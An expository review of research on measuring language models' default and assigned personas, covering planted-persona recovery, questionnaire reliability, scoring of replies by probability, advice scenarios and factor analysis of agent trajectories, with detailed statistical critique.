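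The ratings put a pair of responses, one from each version, in the right order 94% of the time on the same set of statements and 88% of the time on other sets. A third model, acting as judge, found at least one description that matched the planted persona in every run. That is a lenient standard, since there were up to 35 descriptions to choose from. The average share of sets that produced a match, 65%, is more informative. The judge agreed with two human raters on 83% and 77% of a sample of 60 descriptions, and the raters agreed with each other on 77%. Some of the personas are near duplicates, such as wanting to be popular and wanting a large following, so a match does not always single out one persona.

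Pope and colleagues also used the same procedure to compare Llama-2-7B with a version finetuned to forget the Harry Potter books. None of the descriptions from 135 sets of persona statements passed the test, which shows that the procedure does not always produce a difference.

Recovery varied widely between personas. A planted wish to influence the world showed up in 88% of the sets, opposition to immigration in 38% and opposition to LGBTQ rights in 10%. Pope and colleagues suggest that the model was reluctant to express the last two at all, in which case no choice of questions would help much. Support for gun rights, at 46%, differed because the model expressed it readily when the statements touched on a related subject. The researchers selected these 36 personas expecting them to show in open-ended text, so the results are little evidence about traits that rarely come up in conversation.

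This design is harder to use on a default persona. Each description covers how a model with a planted persona differs from the same model without one. The default persona is the one the model has when nothing is planted, so a researcher would have to compare it with something else, such as another company's model, and the description would then depend on which model they picked.

### From a questionnaire to a life story and back

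The planted personas so far were short labels or lists of attributes. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) instead used the personalities of 290 real people. Each person had completed a 60-item questionnaire on the six HEXACO traits (honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness) and scales for trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits.

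In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers and some biographical facts into a prompt of about 1,000 words, which began with a phrase like "You are someone who...". GPT-4.1 then answered a 24-part life story interview as that person, producing around 8,000 words about childhood, turning points and plans. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only the story and filled in the questionnaire as it predicted the narrator would.

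The recovered trait scores correlated with the real ones at 0.75 on average, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. Unlike PD-Agent's measure, this one has a baseline, since the correlation would have been about zero if the scorer had given everyone the same flattering profile or mixed up the participants. Scoring the prompts directly instead of the stories gave 0.88, so the stories kept most of the information in the prompts. Nine combinations of story-writing and scoring models gave correlations between 0.72 and 0.75.

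Wigler and colleagues checked two ways in which the answers might have leaked through:

- **Biography.** A model removed the biographical details from the personality prompts. Other models then had to pick the prompt behind each story from a line-up of five. Two of them succeeded 79% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A third reached 95%, but it was the model that had removed the details, so the researchers set its result aside.
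- **Copied questions.** No sentence in the stories, which ran to about 2.3 million words, came close to repeating a questionnaire item. The test measured the proportion of words that two sentences share, and flagged anything above 0.7.

These controls rule out the crudest explanations but not paraphrase, since a sentence can restate a questionnaire item in mostly different words. Each story contained about eight self-descriptions that overlapped with the questionnaire in theme. The line-up has a similar weakness, because the edited prompts still contained concrete examples of behaviour that a story might have reused.

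The larger limitation is that GPT-4.1 had a full written account of the personality it was expressing. Real people do not write from such an account, and their personalities are much harder to recover. Wigler and colleagues list earlier studies that inferred personality from people's interviews, life stories and other writing, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.53. In their own data, scores based on participants' real conversations had correlations of 0.05 to 0.42 with the questionnaires, depending on the trait. The conversations lasted only three minutes each, so the comparison is unfair, but it still supports the suspicion that a persona is easier to recover when someone has written it down.

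Wigler and colleagues also asked whether the invented narrators behaved like the people they were based on. Models rated ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in the stories and in the real conversations. The two sets of ratings were weakly correlated, at 0.27 or less for each feature. Wigler and colleagues count nine of the ten correlations as significant, but according to the p-values in their appendix, only five meet the stricter threshold they had set to account for making ten comparisons.

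### The model underneath the role

A model keeps habits of its own when it is given a persona. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, gave nine models the same five personas and had them list up to 25 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions, such as what the meaning of life is. A simple classifier that used the ideas in a list identified which model had written it 87.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When the model was already known, a classifier identified the persona only 32.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

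This signature is not a default persona in the full sense, because a model's favourite ideas are not quite its values or traits. But the responses of a model playing a role reflect both the role and the signature, and a planted-persona test only measures whether a method recovers the role. A method could recover every role perfectly and still miss whatever the model contributes to all of them.

Wigler and colleagues measured some default personality scores to work out where their recovered scores went wrong. With no personality assigned, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast all rated themselves 5.0 out of 5 for honesty-humility and between 1.0 and 1.3 for emotionality. The human averages were 3.43 and 3.29. These defaults also affected the role-play. In the stories that GPT-4.1 wrote and Sonnet scored, the default raised honesty-humility by 1.78 points and the assigned personality lowered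 it by only 1.41, so the scores were about 0.37 too high.

An error like this hardly affects the main result, because adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves a correlation unchanged. The round-trip test measures how well a method puts 290 people in the right order. With a single default persona there is no one to rank, so the level of the scores matters, and a constant error shifts that level.

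The level of emotionality also depended on how the researchers measured it. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.0 when it answered the questionnaire about itself, and 2.2 when Sonnet scored a life story Grok had written with no personality assigned. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.3 and 2.8, respectively. Sonnet's skill at recovering assigned personalities does not show which score better describes either model.

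## Profiles from questionnaires and from the probability of real replies

A researcher can describe a model's default persona with a questionnaire, which requires no interviewer, life story or planted persona. The model rates a list of statements, and the researcher averages the ratings into a profile. The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) has 44 statements, such as "is talkative", which the respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) covers Schwartz's ten values with 40 short descriptions of people, and the respondent rates their similarity to each person from 1 to 6.

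Some statements count against a trait. Agreeing with "tends to be quiet" is evidence of low extraversion, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 6 before averaging. A model that answers 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to "tends to be quiet" scores (4 + 4)/2 = 4. A model that answers 4 to both scores (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the midpoint, because its tendency to agree cancels out.

A score is reliable if measuring again, or measuring with different items, gives a similar result. Researchers often check the second kind of reliability with Cronbach's alpha, where k is the number of items:

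α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

α is 0 when the items vary independently across respondents and approaches 1 when they rise and fall together. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the BFI-44 reached 0.78 for openness, 0.80 for neuroticism, 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but only 0.17 for extraversion. The researchers attribute the low extraversion value to a tendency to agree with items. A model that readily agrees scores as extraverted on the five items worded towards the trait and as introverted on the three worded against it, so scores on the two groups move in opposite directions. Dropping the reverse-worded items raised α to 0.93, but a scale without them can't distinguish an extraverted model from one that agrees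 with everything.

A reliable score may still not be valid, meaning that it may not measure the trait it is named after. A model that had only learned that assistants are supposed to be kind could agree with every statement about kindness, and its agreeableness score would be reliable no matter how it treated rude users. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) write in *Personality Without Persons?* that it is unclear whether inventories validated on humans apply to language models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that Big Five scores were reliable but failed to predict behaviour, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also describes a gap between scores and behaviour.

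### Changing the order of the questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) ran PERSIST, the largest study of how much profiles vary, and reported it in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave models the BFI-44 and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, asking the questions one at a time within a single conversation. They tested each model with 250 random question orders at temperature 0, so that only the order changed.

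The models' answers changed with the order of the questions. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions. A model that answered 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages eight to ten BFI answers, and if these varied independently, the average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. They probably don't, since they come from the same conversation. Still, the large models' instability looks more modest on this scale than the paper's conclusion that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour would suggest. The small models' instability is a more serious problem.

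At temperature 0, question order can only matter if the model sees its earlier answers. Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of seeing them directly, using reworded questions. It made responses more consistent in the four models above 50 billion parameters and much less consistent in the 19 smaller ones. The large models may be keeping to the persona their first answers suggested, as models did in the nonsense-question experiment.

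The researchers also used 100 paraphrases of each question, and for the large models this rewording produced more variation than reordering did. Letting models reason before answering also increased the variation, although the models became more certain of the number they gave. The variation probably increased because a model writes a different justification each time and then answers in line with it.

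Tosato and colleagues tested whether the human content of the questions made the answers vary by rewriting the items to suit a language model. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before.

Question order affects some models' profiles more than others. *CAPE* (2025) compared random order with grouping the questions by trait and with rotating through the traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept stable profiles, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted, most of all when the questions were grouped. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found very little variation across five repeated measurements under neutral conditions, then changed the profiles by placing the models in different locations and events. Conscientiousness fell several times further in agents built with the AutoGen framework than in those built with CAMEL. So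 a profile can be highly repeatable under one set of conditions and still poorly predict the profile under another.

### One habit that looks like many traits

Putting each question in a separate conversation removes the effect of order, but a single difference between two models can still look like several. For example, two models might differ only in that the first readily claims to have feelings and the second does not. On an empathy questionnaire, the first would agree that it feels other people's pain; on an anxiety questionnaire, that it feels tense; and on a mindfulness questionnaire, that it notices its bodily sensations. The second would disagree each time. A researcher would then report that the first model is more empathetic, more anxious and more mindful.

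In symbols, each score mixes the trait with the habit:

score of model m on questionnaire q = trait(m, q) + weight(q) × habit(m)

If the habit accounts for half the variance of every score, the scores for two unrelated traits will correlate at 0.5. Adding questionnaires would only produce more apparent differences of the same kind.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a habit in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires, on subjects from emotion regulation to political values. Each request contained a single statement, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items to capture a main pattern of difference between the models' answers. They then rescaled each questionnaire's scores to the same variance and applied principal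 component analysis to a table with a row for each model and a column for each questionnaire. This technique finds the weighted sum of the questionnaire scores that varies most across the models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Each questionnaire contributes equally to the total variance, so the first component accounts for as much as 21 of the 45 questionnaires. The same figure would result if every pair of questionnaires correlated at about 0.46, ignoring signs. Scores on 32 of the 45 correlated with the component above 0.5, and the strongest correlations included those for empathy (0.95), mindfulness (0.94) and difficulty in regulating emotions (0.93). The 47.1% is a share of the variance in these summary scores, not in the raw answers. Choosing one prominent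 pattern from each questionnaire may also favour a habit that runs through all of them.

Plisiecki and colleagues call this the Pinocchio dimension and offer several pieces of evidence about its meaning:

- **Wording.** Statements whose answers rose with the component tended to lie near words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "nausea" and "grief". The link was weak, explaining about 7% of the variation between statements.
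- **Answering as a typical human.** When the prompt asked for a typical person's answers, the models' disagreement fell by about 61%. A score that gave more weight to the statements where disagreement fell most correlated with the component at 0.86.
- **Human ratings.** Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rated 300 statements. Among the 289 that the researchers could match to the component, those about inner life went with higher scores on it (a correlation of 0.23) and those that make the speaker look good went with lower ones (−0.39). Both links held after adjusting for four other properties, and the six ratings together explained 22.1% of the variation.

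Models at one end of the component therefore seem more willing to claim experiences, including unflattering ones, while those at the other end give more socially desirable answers, meaning answers that make a good impression. This tendency would explain profiles like that of GPT-4.1, which rated itself 5.0 out of 5 for honesty-humility.

A general tendency to agree with statements could also explain part of the component. The score in the second piece of evidence adds up answers without reversing any items, so a model that picks high numbers will score high. Seven of the ten statements with the most negative correlations, including "How I dress is important to me", come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose published form numbers answers from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that numbering, the models high on the component also agreed with those statements.

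Two models from the same company can score very differently on this component. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored −7.54, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.52. Anyone comparing the personalities of two such models should first check how much of the difference this component explains. A model's claim in a questionnaire to have an experience is not evidence that it has one.

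### Scoring replies instead of self-descriptions

If the problem is asking a model about itself, a researcher can instead look at how it responds to users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, did this without judging any free text. They took 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five prepared replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close these replies were to their own thinking and had filled in short questionnaires on values and personality. A reply was tagged with a trait if people who scored high on that trait tended to identify with the reply (a correlation of at least 0.30).

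Song and colleagues then computed how probable each tagged reply was as the model's answer to the query. For a trait c, they averaged first within each query and then across queries:

score(c) = (1/|S_c|) Σ_{s in S_c} [ (1/|R_{c,s}|) Σ_{r in R_{c,s}} log P(r | s) ]

S_c is the set of queries with at least one reply tagged c, and R_{c,s} is the set of replies to query s that are tagged c. A reply's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

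Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job for a six-month sailing trip. One reply recommends going and is tagged "stimulation", and the other recommends keeping the job and is tagged "security". If their log-probabilities are −150 and −160, the model is about 22,000 times as likely to produce the first reply word for word, so stimulation ranks above security. Any exact paragraph is extremely improbable, so only the relative probability of the two replies matters.

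The researchers applied the method to eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They ranked the traits for each model and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the last column of the table, they divided each reply's log-probability by its number of tokens.

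| Rankings compared | Average correlation, whole reply | Average correlation, per token |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 (values) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 (Big Five) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Replies and PVQ-40 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Replies and PVQ-21 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Replies and BFI-44 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Replies and BFI-10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The questionnaires agree with one another far better than with the replies, partly because the PVQ-21 and BFI-10 are abridged versions of the longer questionnaires. The averages also obscure large differences between models. Correlations between the replies and the Big Five questionnaires ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, but such a wide range is easy to get with only five traits to rank.

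The two methods' rankings differ less at the top. Benevolence had the highest reply-based score in seven of the eight models and universalism in the eighth, and the PVQ-40 placed benevolence among the top three values, sometimes tied, for all eight. Both methods suggest that the models favour kindness. For the other values, the direction of the difference usually depends on the model, but power ranked higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40 for all eight.

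Profiles from replies can also be wrong, partly because replies differ in length. If the reply about sailing has 100 tokens and the one about keeping the job has 120, their average log probabilities per token are −1.50 and −1.33, and security now ranks first. Summing the log probabilities penalises long replies, while averaging them removes the penalty but no longer measures the probability of the reply. The table shows how much the choice between summing and averaging affects the results for values, although the gap between the two kinds of agreement was statistically significant with both methods.

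Different traits are also averaged over different queries. If a second query has a stimulation reply at −190 and no security reply, stimulation's average drops to −170 while security's stays at −160. The ranking reverses even though the model never preferred a security reply. The formula does not subtract each query's typical value, and averaging over many queries only partly solves this. Power has 45 queries, self-direction 9 and neuroticism 5.

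The replies are also fixed, and a model may never write anything like them. The method does not measure what the model would have written instead. To check how much this matters, Song and colleagues sampled ten of each model's own replies per query and ranked them together with the five prepared ones. The best prepared reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, but the median ranged from 1 for the GPT-OSS models to 11 for the Gemma models. The method also needs token probabilities, which outside researchers often cannot get for commercial models.

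Human participants whom the researchers had held out when assigning the tags identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, but the partial correlations were only 0.06 for values and 0.03 for the Big Five. Small correlations are expected because single ratings are noisy, but these results give little reason to assume that a valid questionnaire would have agreed closely with the replies.

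### Statements that reveal what they measure

One apparent advantage of questionnaires is that models answer them consistently. A model that agrees with one statement about benevolence tends to agree with the others, and researchers have taken this as a sign of a stable disposition. Song and colleagues measured this consistency as the share of the variation in item scores that the trait labels explain. The labels explained 53% of the variation for the PVQ-40 and 49% for the BFI-44, compared with 23% and 9% when they were randomly shuffled. For the replies, the share was no higher than chance. People's ratings of the same replies did follow the value labels to some extent, so the replies carry at least some information about values. For the Big Five, even the human ratings showed no significant pattern.

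The consistency could come from models recognising which trait an item measures, which would let them give a suitable answer every time, whatever their own tendencies. "Has a forgiving nature" is clearly about agreeableness, while a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing is not. When Song and colleagues asked the models whether an item measured a given trait, the models' average F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies.

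To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote all 84 statements in the two long questionnaires. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". For the BFI-44, the share of variation explained by the labels fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. For the PVQ-40, it fell from 53% to 43%, and in only five of the eight. Average agreement with the reply-based profiles rose for both questionnaires. The BFI-44 result is good evidence that wording matters, but the new statements are also more specific, and people might answer them less consistently too.

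Post-training seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the share for the original PVQ-40 from 42% to 61%, while the share for the reworded version stayed at about 45%. We would expect this if tuning teaches models which values to endorse when they can tell which value a question is about. However, four pairs are too few to be conclusive, and the BFI-44 did not consistently show the same pattern.

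### When a prompt assigns a persona

Song and colleagues also gave seven of the models demographic personas: male or female, aged 20–39 or over 80, left-wing or right-wing, and with or without a university education. For each persona, they used cosine similarity to compare the change in the model's values with how the corresponding group differs in the European Social Survey.

On the PVQ-40, the similarity averaged 0.60 and reached 0.95 for the younger adults. On the replies, it averaged −0.03, and the changes matched the human direction in 40 of 80 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The prompts did change the reply-based profiles, but not in the way that human groups differ. One reason may be that a persona also changes the style a model is likely to write in, which would alter the probability of fixed replies for reasons unrelated to values.

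Relative to the spread of each profile, the questionnaire changes were also too large, at more than three times the human differences. A model can apply stereotypes about how 80-year-olds feel about tradition when it rates a statement on that subject, and it may exaggerate as people do when they imitate someone. A questionnaire alone could therefore suggest that a prompt has given the model a persona when the model has mostly learned which answers to choose.

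### From statements to advice

Tests with prepared replies don't show what a model would write itself. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely but limit the decision it has to make. Their framework, STAR, starts from questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They first turn each statement about the respondent into advice for others. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" becomes a recommendation that people who are upset at someone try to see that person's side. A language model then writes scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that follows the recommendation and one that goes against it.

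The researchers dropped statements that no adviser could act on, such as those about sweating when anxious, and kept only the 2,262 scenarios that three human reviewers all accepted. Ten other people chose the better action in each scenario, and 25 models, instructed to commit to one action, gave 20 answers each. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned every answer to one of the two actions, and its choices matched the researchers' on all 100 answers they checked.

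Where people were evenly divided, a model's 20 answers favoured the same action more than 91% of the time on average. That comparison is a little unfair, since one person asked 20 times would probably repeat themselves too. The researchers therefore also took a single answer from each of ten models from different families, and average agreement was still at least 83%. Agreement here means the share of answers on the larger side, so ten coin tosses would average about 62%. The models seem to share much of their default persona, at least when they give advice.

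Sometimes the shared preference goes against a clear human majority. When eight of the ten people agreed, even the strongest models recommended the opposite action in roughly 15–20% of scenarios. Some of these majorities will be due to the small sample. If the wider population were split 60–40, eight or more of ten people would side with the majority about one time in six. But models also disagreed with unanimous groups. In one scenario, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had checked neither their savings nor their work schedule. All ten people recommended waiting, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking. In another, a manager and their team were both afraid of layoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended that the manager admit this fear to the team, while nine of the ten people recommended hiding it.

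Taubenfeld and colleagues also had the models rate the adapted statements directly. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios where people disagreed. Those scenarios are close calls by design, so recommending the impulsive action in 50% of them is not equivalent to a rating in the middle of the scale. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that the ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others. Even so, a model that tells a user to book a trip might act less impulsively when making the purchase itself, for example by checking the calendar first.

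## Traits extracted from records of what models do

Researchers can see how models act when making their own decisions by studying them as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, such as running commands, searching files or filling in forms. The record of one run, called a trajectory, includes what the model wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects the model to its tools, supplies instructions and limits how long a run can last.

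*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that models with the same success rate on coding tasks can work through the code differently, for example in how much they backtrack. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, asked whether differences like these amount to traits. Their method, A-B-D (for "Agent Behavioral-Data"), looks for patterns in trajectories that other people had already published, without starting from a list of traits.

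### From public records to 318 features

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks. They removed runs by unsuitable models (such as versions finetuned for one task), runs with an unidentified harness and runs too short to describe, leaving 213,796. They then required at least ten trajectories for each combination of model, task type and harness, and at least two task types for each model, which left 179,747. From each combination they took at most 30 trajectories, balancing successes and failures where possible, for a total of 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, 12 types of task and 50 harnesses.

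Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, supplies 51% of this sample through two separate collections, although the researchers write that no single source dominates it. The traits therefore mostly describe how models behave during technical work.

Next, they turned each trajectory into numbers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, picked out up to three short quotes from every step and labelled each quote with a type of action. The labels come from Act-ONOMY, a classification described in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026). Its ten groups include planning, reasoning, retrieval, executing and reflection. In a step that reads "The build failed because there is no compiler. I'll install one and try again," the first sentence might count as reasoning and the second as planning.

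The researchers derived 211 action features from the labels. These cover how often each type of action occurs, which types occur in the same step, which type follows which, and whether a type comes early or late in the run. Another 107 features describe language. After removing code, file paths and similar material, the researchers counted words with LIWC-22, a program that sorts words into categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty.

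The action labels are the weakest part of the method. A person labelled 56 steps to compare with the annotator model's labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The person found planning in 11 steps and the annotator model found it in 22, and a kappa of 0.22 implies that only seven steps were in both groups. Averaging over thousands of steps largely removes random mistakes, but not systematic ones. If the annotator model treats every "let me" as a plan, models that often write "let me" will appear to plan a lot.

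### Separating the model from its task and harness

A model may plan more than another because its harness told it to. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) criticises a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one harness with DeepSeek-V3 in another, because nobody can tell from it whether the model or the harness caused a difference. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two by fitting this equation to each feature:

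yᵢ = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the feature's value in trajectory i, μ is a baseline, and eᵢ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The researchers then subtracted the estimated effects of task and harness and added back c̄, the average of those effects over all trajectories:

adjusted yᵢ = yᵢ − (α(task) + β(harness)) + c̄

Suppose planning makes up 30% of the labelled actions in a trajectory. If the task type adds 6 percentage points, the harness adds 10 and the average offset is 4, the adjusted value is 30 − 6 − 10 + 4 = 18%.

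The fit needs the γ term even though the researchers don't subtract it. If one model accounts for nearly all the runs in a harness, a fit without γ would count that model's habits as an effect of the harness and remove them. The researchers also dropped any harness that had run only one model.

The equation assumes that a harness affects every model equally. Suppose model A plans in 20% of steps in one harness and 40% in another, while model B plans in 10% and 50%. On average, the second harness adds 30 points. Subtracting 30 points from each model's second figure leaves A with 20% and 10% and B with 10% and 20%. Both models then average 15% and look identical, although they differ in both harnesses.

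Research on agents' success rates gives some idea of how common this problem might be. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) split the variation in coding ability among agents whose models and harnesses overlapped enough to compare. Models accounted for 81% of it, harnesses for 14%, and specific pairings of the two for 5%. A pairing can still matter in individual cases, as when one company's harness gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result and GPT-4o one of its worst.

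*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's success rate on simulated customer-service tasks by up to 0.267. However, with 15 tasks and one attempt at each, chance alone could move a score by about half that much.

The pairing of model and harness may matter more for style than for success. Zhao and colleagues' rules for cleaning text keep fields named "plan" and "analysis", so some harnesses evidently make the model fill these in. Requiring a plan would change a model that rarely writes plans much more than one that always does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends running at least two models in the same two harnesses, with everything else held constant. Public records weren't collected this way, so A-B-D has to rely on the statistical adjustment.

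### Three filters

A feature could differ between models by accident, so Zhao and colleagues put all 318 through three tests.

The test of stability asks whether a model behaves similarly in different runs of the same type of task. For each combination of model and task type, the researchers split the trajectories randomly into halves and averaged the feature in each half. They then calculated the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Because half the data gives a noisier average than all of it, they applied the Spearman–Brown correction:

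reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.6 becomes 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, which passes the threshold of 0.7. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.67 and fails. After this test, 179 features remained.

The consistency test checks whether the same models score high on a feature across different types of task. For each feature, the researchers correlated the models' average scores between every pair of task types that shared at least four models, and kept the feature if the mean correlation was at least 0.3. A feature that separates models clearly in coding but nowhere else would fail. This left 118 features.

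The threshold of 0.3 is low, but people's behaviour rarely correlates more strongly than that across situations. Averaging over task types also raises reliability. If every pair of task types correlates at 0.3, an average over all 12 has a reliability of 0.84. But an average over two has a reliability of only 0.46, and two were enough for a model to enter the study.

The last test measures how much of a feature's variation lies between models and how much lies between runs of the same model:

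ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

If the variance is 4 between models and 16 within them, the ICC (intraclass correlation) is 0.20, which passes the threshold of 0.10. With variances of 1 and 19 it is 0.05, which fails. This left 79 features, 31 of action and 48 of language. Three of them show the range:

| Feature | Stability | Consistency | ICC |
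|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "we" | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of actions labelled planning | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Share of actions labelled retrieval | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Even for "we", about half of the variation is between runs of the same model, so a single trajectory is a poor guide to any of these traits.

The filters also limit what kind of persona A-B-D can find. If every model were equally reckless, recklessness would fail the last test, even though it would be an important part of every model's default persona. Carefulness that a model shows only when deleting files would probably fail the consistency test. The traits that pass describe how models differ from one another in most kinds of work.

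### How factor analysis works

Many of the 79 features rise and fall together, and factor analysis looks for a smaller number of latent dimensions that would explain this. Each feature has a loading on each factor, which says how strongly the two go together. In matrix form, the model is

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where R contains the correlations between features, Λ contains the loadings, and Ψ contains the variance that each feature shares with no other. For any two features, the factors imply a correlation equal to the sum of the products of their loadings. Zhao and colleagues analysed action and language separately. On the two action factors, the share of planning has loadings of 0.78 and 0.53, and the share of reasoning has loadings of 0.30 and 0.95. The implied correlation is 0.78 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.95 = 0.74.

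The researchers chose the number of factors by parallel analysis. They simulated 500 tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and measured how much variation the strongest factors in these tables accounted for. They kept a real factor only if it was stronger than the 95th percentile of the random factors of the same rank. For example, if the real factors had strengths of 8, 3 and 1.4 and the random thresholds were 2.1, 1.8 and 1.6, they would keep the first two. In the study, the procedure gave two factors for action, which explained 78% of the variance in the action features, and four for language, which explained 71% of the variance in the language features.

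The data do not determine the factors uniquely. We can think of the two loadings as coordinates on a map. If we turn the axes, every coordinate changes, but the points stay where they are. The last two columns below show the result of turning the axes by 45 degrees:

| Feature | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, turned | Factor 2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planning | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.93 | −0.18 |
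| Share of reasoning | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Both versions imply a correlation of 0.74 and fit the data equally well, but they suggest different traits. In the original version, one factor mainly reflects planning and the other mainly reflects reasoning. In the rotated version, one factor reflects thinking aloud in general, and the other separates models that analyse more from models that plan more.

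Zhao and colleagues chose among these versions using varimax, which rotates the axes until each factor has some large loadings and many small ones. This makes the factors easier to interpret but not more accurate. Varimax also keeps the factors at right angles, so planning and reasoning end up on uncorrelated dimensions even though the two features correlate strongly.

The output is a table of numbers with columns headed F1, F2 and so on. The researchers then name each column based on the features that load most on it.

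### The six factors

Scores on each factor are in standard deviations from the average model:

| Factor | What a high scorer does | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States a plan at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.98) | GPT-5.1 (−2.65) |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code (3.22) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (−1.53) |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o (3.17) | GPT-5 Codex (−1.86) |
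| Responsible | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (4.33) | Qwen3.6-27B (−1.54) |
| Energetic | Narrates its work, with phrases like "let me check" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (1.92) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−2.22) |
| Absolutist | Uses words like "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro (4.18) | GPT-5.6 Sol (−1.85) |

The two action factors are simpler than their descriptions suggest. Zhao and colleagues say that a planful model returns to planning after evaluating, reflecting or deciding, because the rates of those transitions have high loadings. But a model that plans in 80% of its steps, chosen at random, will plan after 80% of its evaluations, reflections and decisions, even with no tendency to return to planning. Much of the 78% of variance that the two factors explain may come from counting planning and reasoning in several ways.

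Almost every OpenAI model scores below zero on planful. OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning of its commercial models, so some of their plans may be missing from the trajectories. This probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the two GPT-OSS models also score low, at −1.28 and −1.71, and anyone running them can read their reasoning.

The names of the language factors need even more care. The "responsible" factor loads most highly on confident, socially oriented wording, references to other people, politeness and affiliation, and negatively on "I" and words of certainty. These features don't measure whether a model takes care or owns up to mistakes. A model could write "we should tidy this up, thanks" and then delete the wrong folder. "Collegial wording" would be a safer name. Similarly, "talkative" describes the form of sentences, not how much a model writes.

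### Stability, success and age

To see whether the factors depended on any one type of task, Zhao and colleagues removed each of the 12 types in turn and repeated the whole procedure. They compared the old and new loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is their cosine similarity. By convention, 0.95 or more means that two factors are the same. Both action factors reappeared every time, with a coefficient of at least 0.97. Different factors can also score fairly high on this measure, but 0.97 is well above the 0.79 between planful and deliberate.

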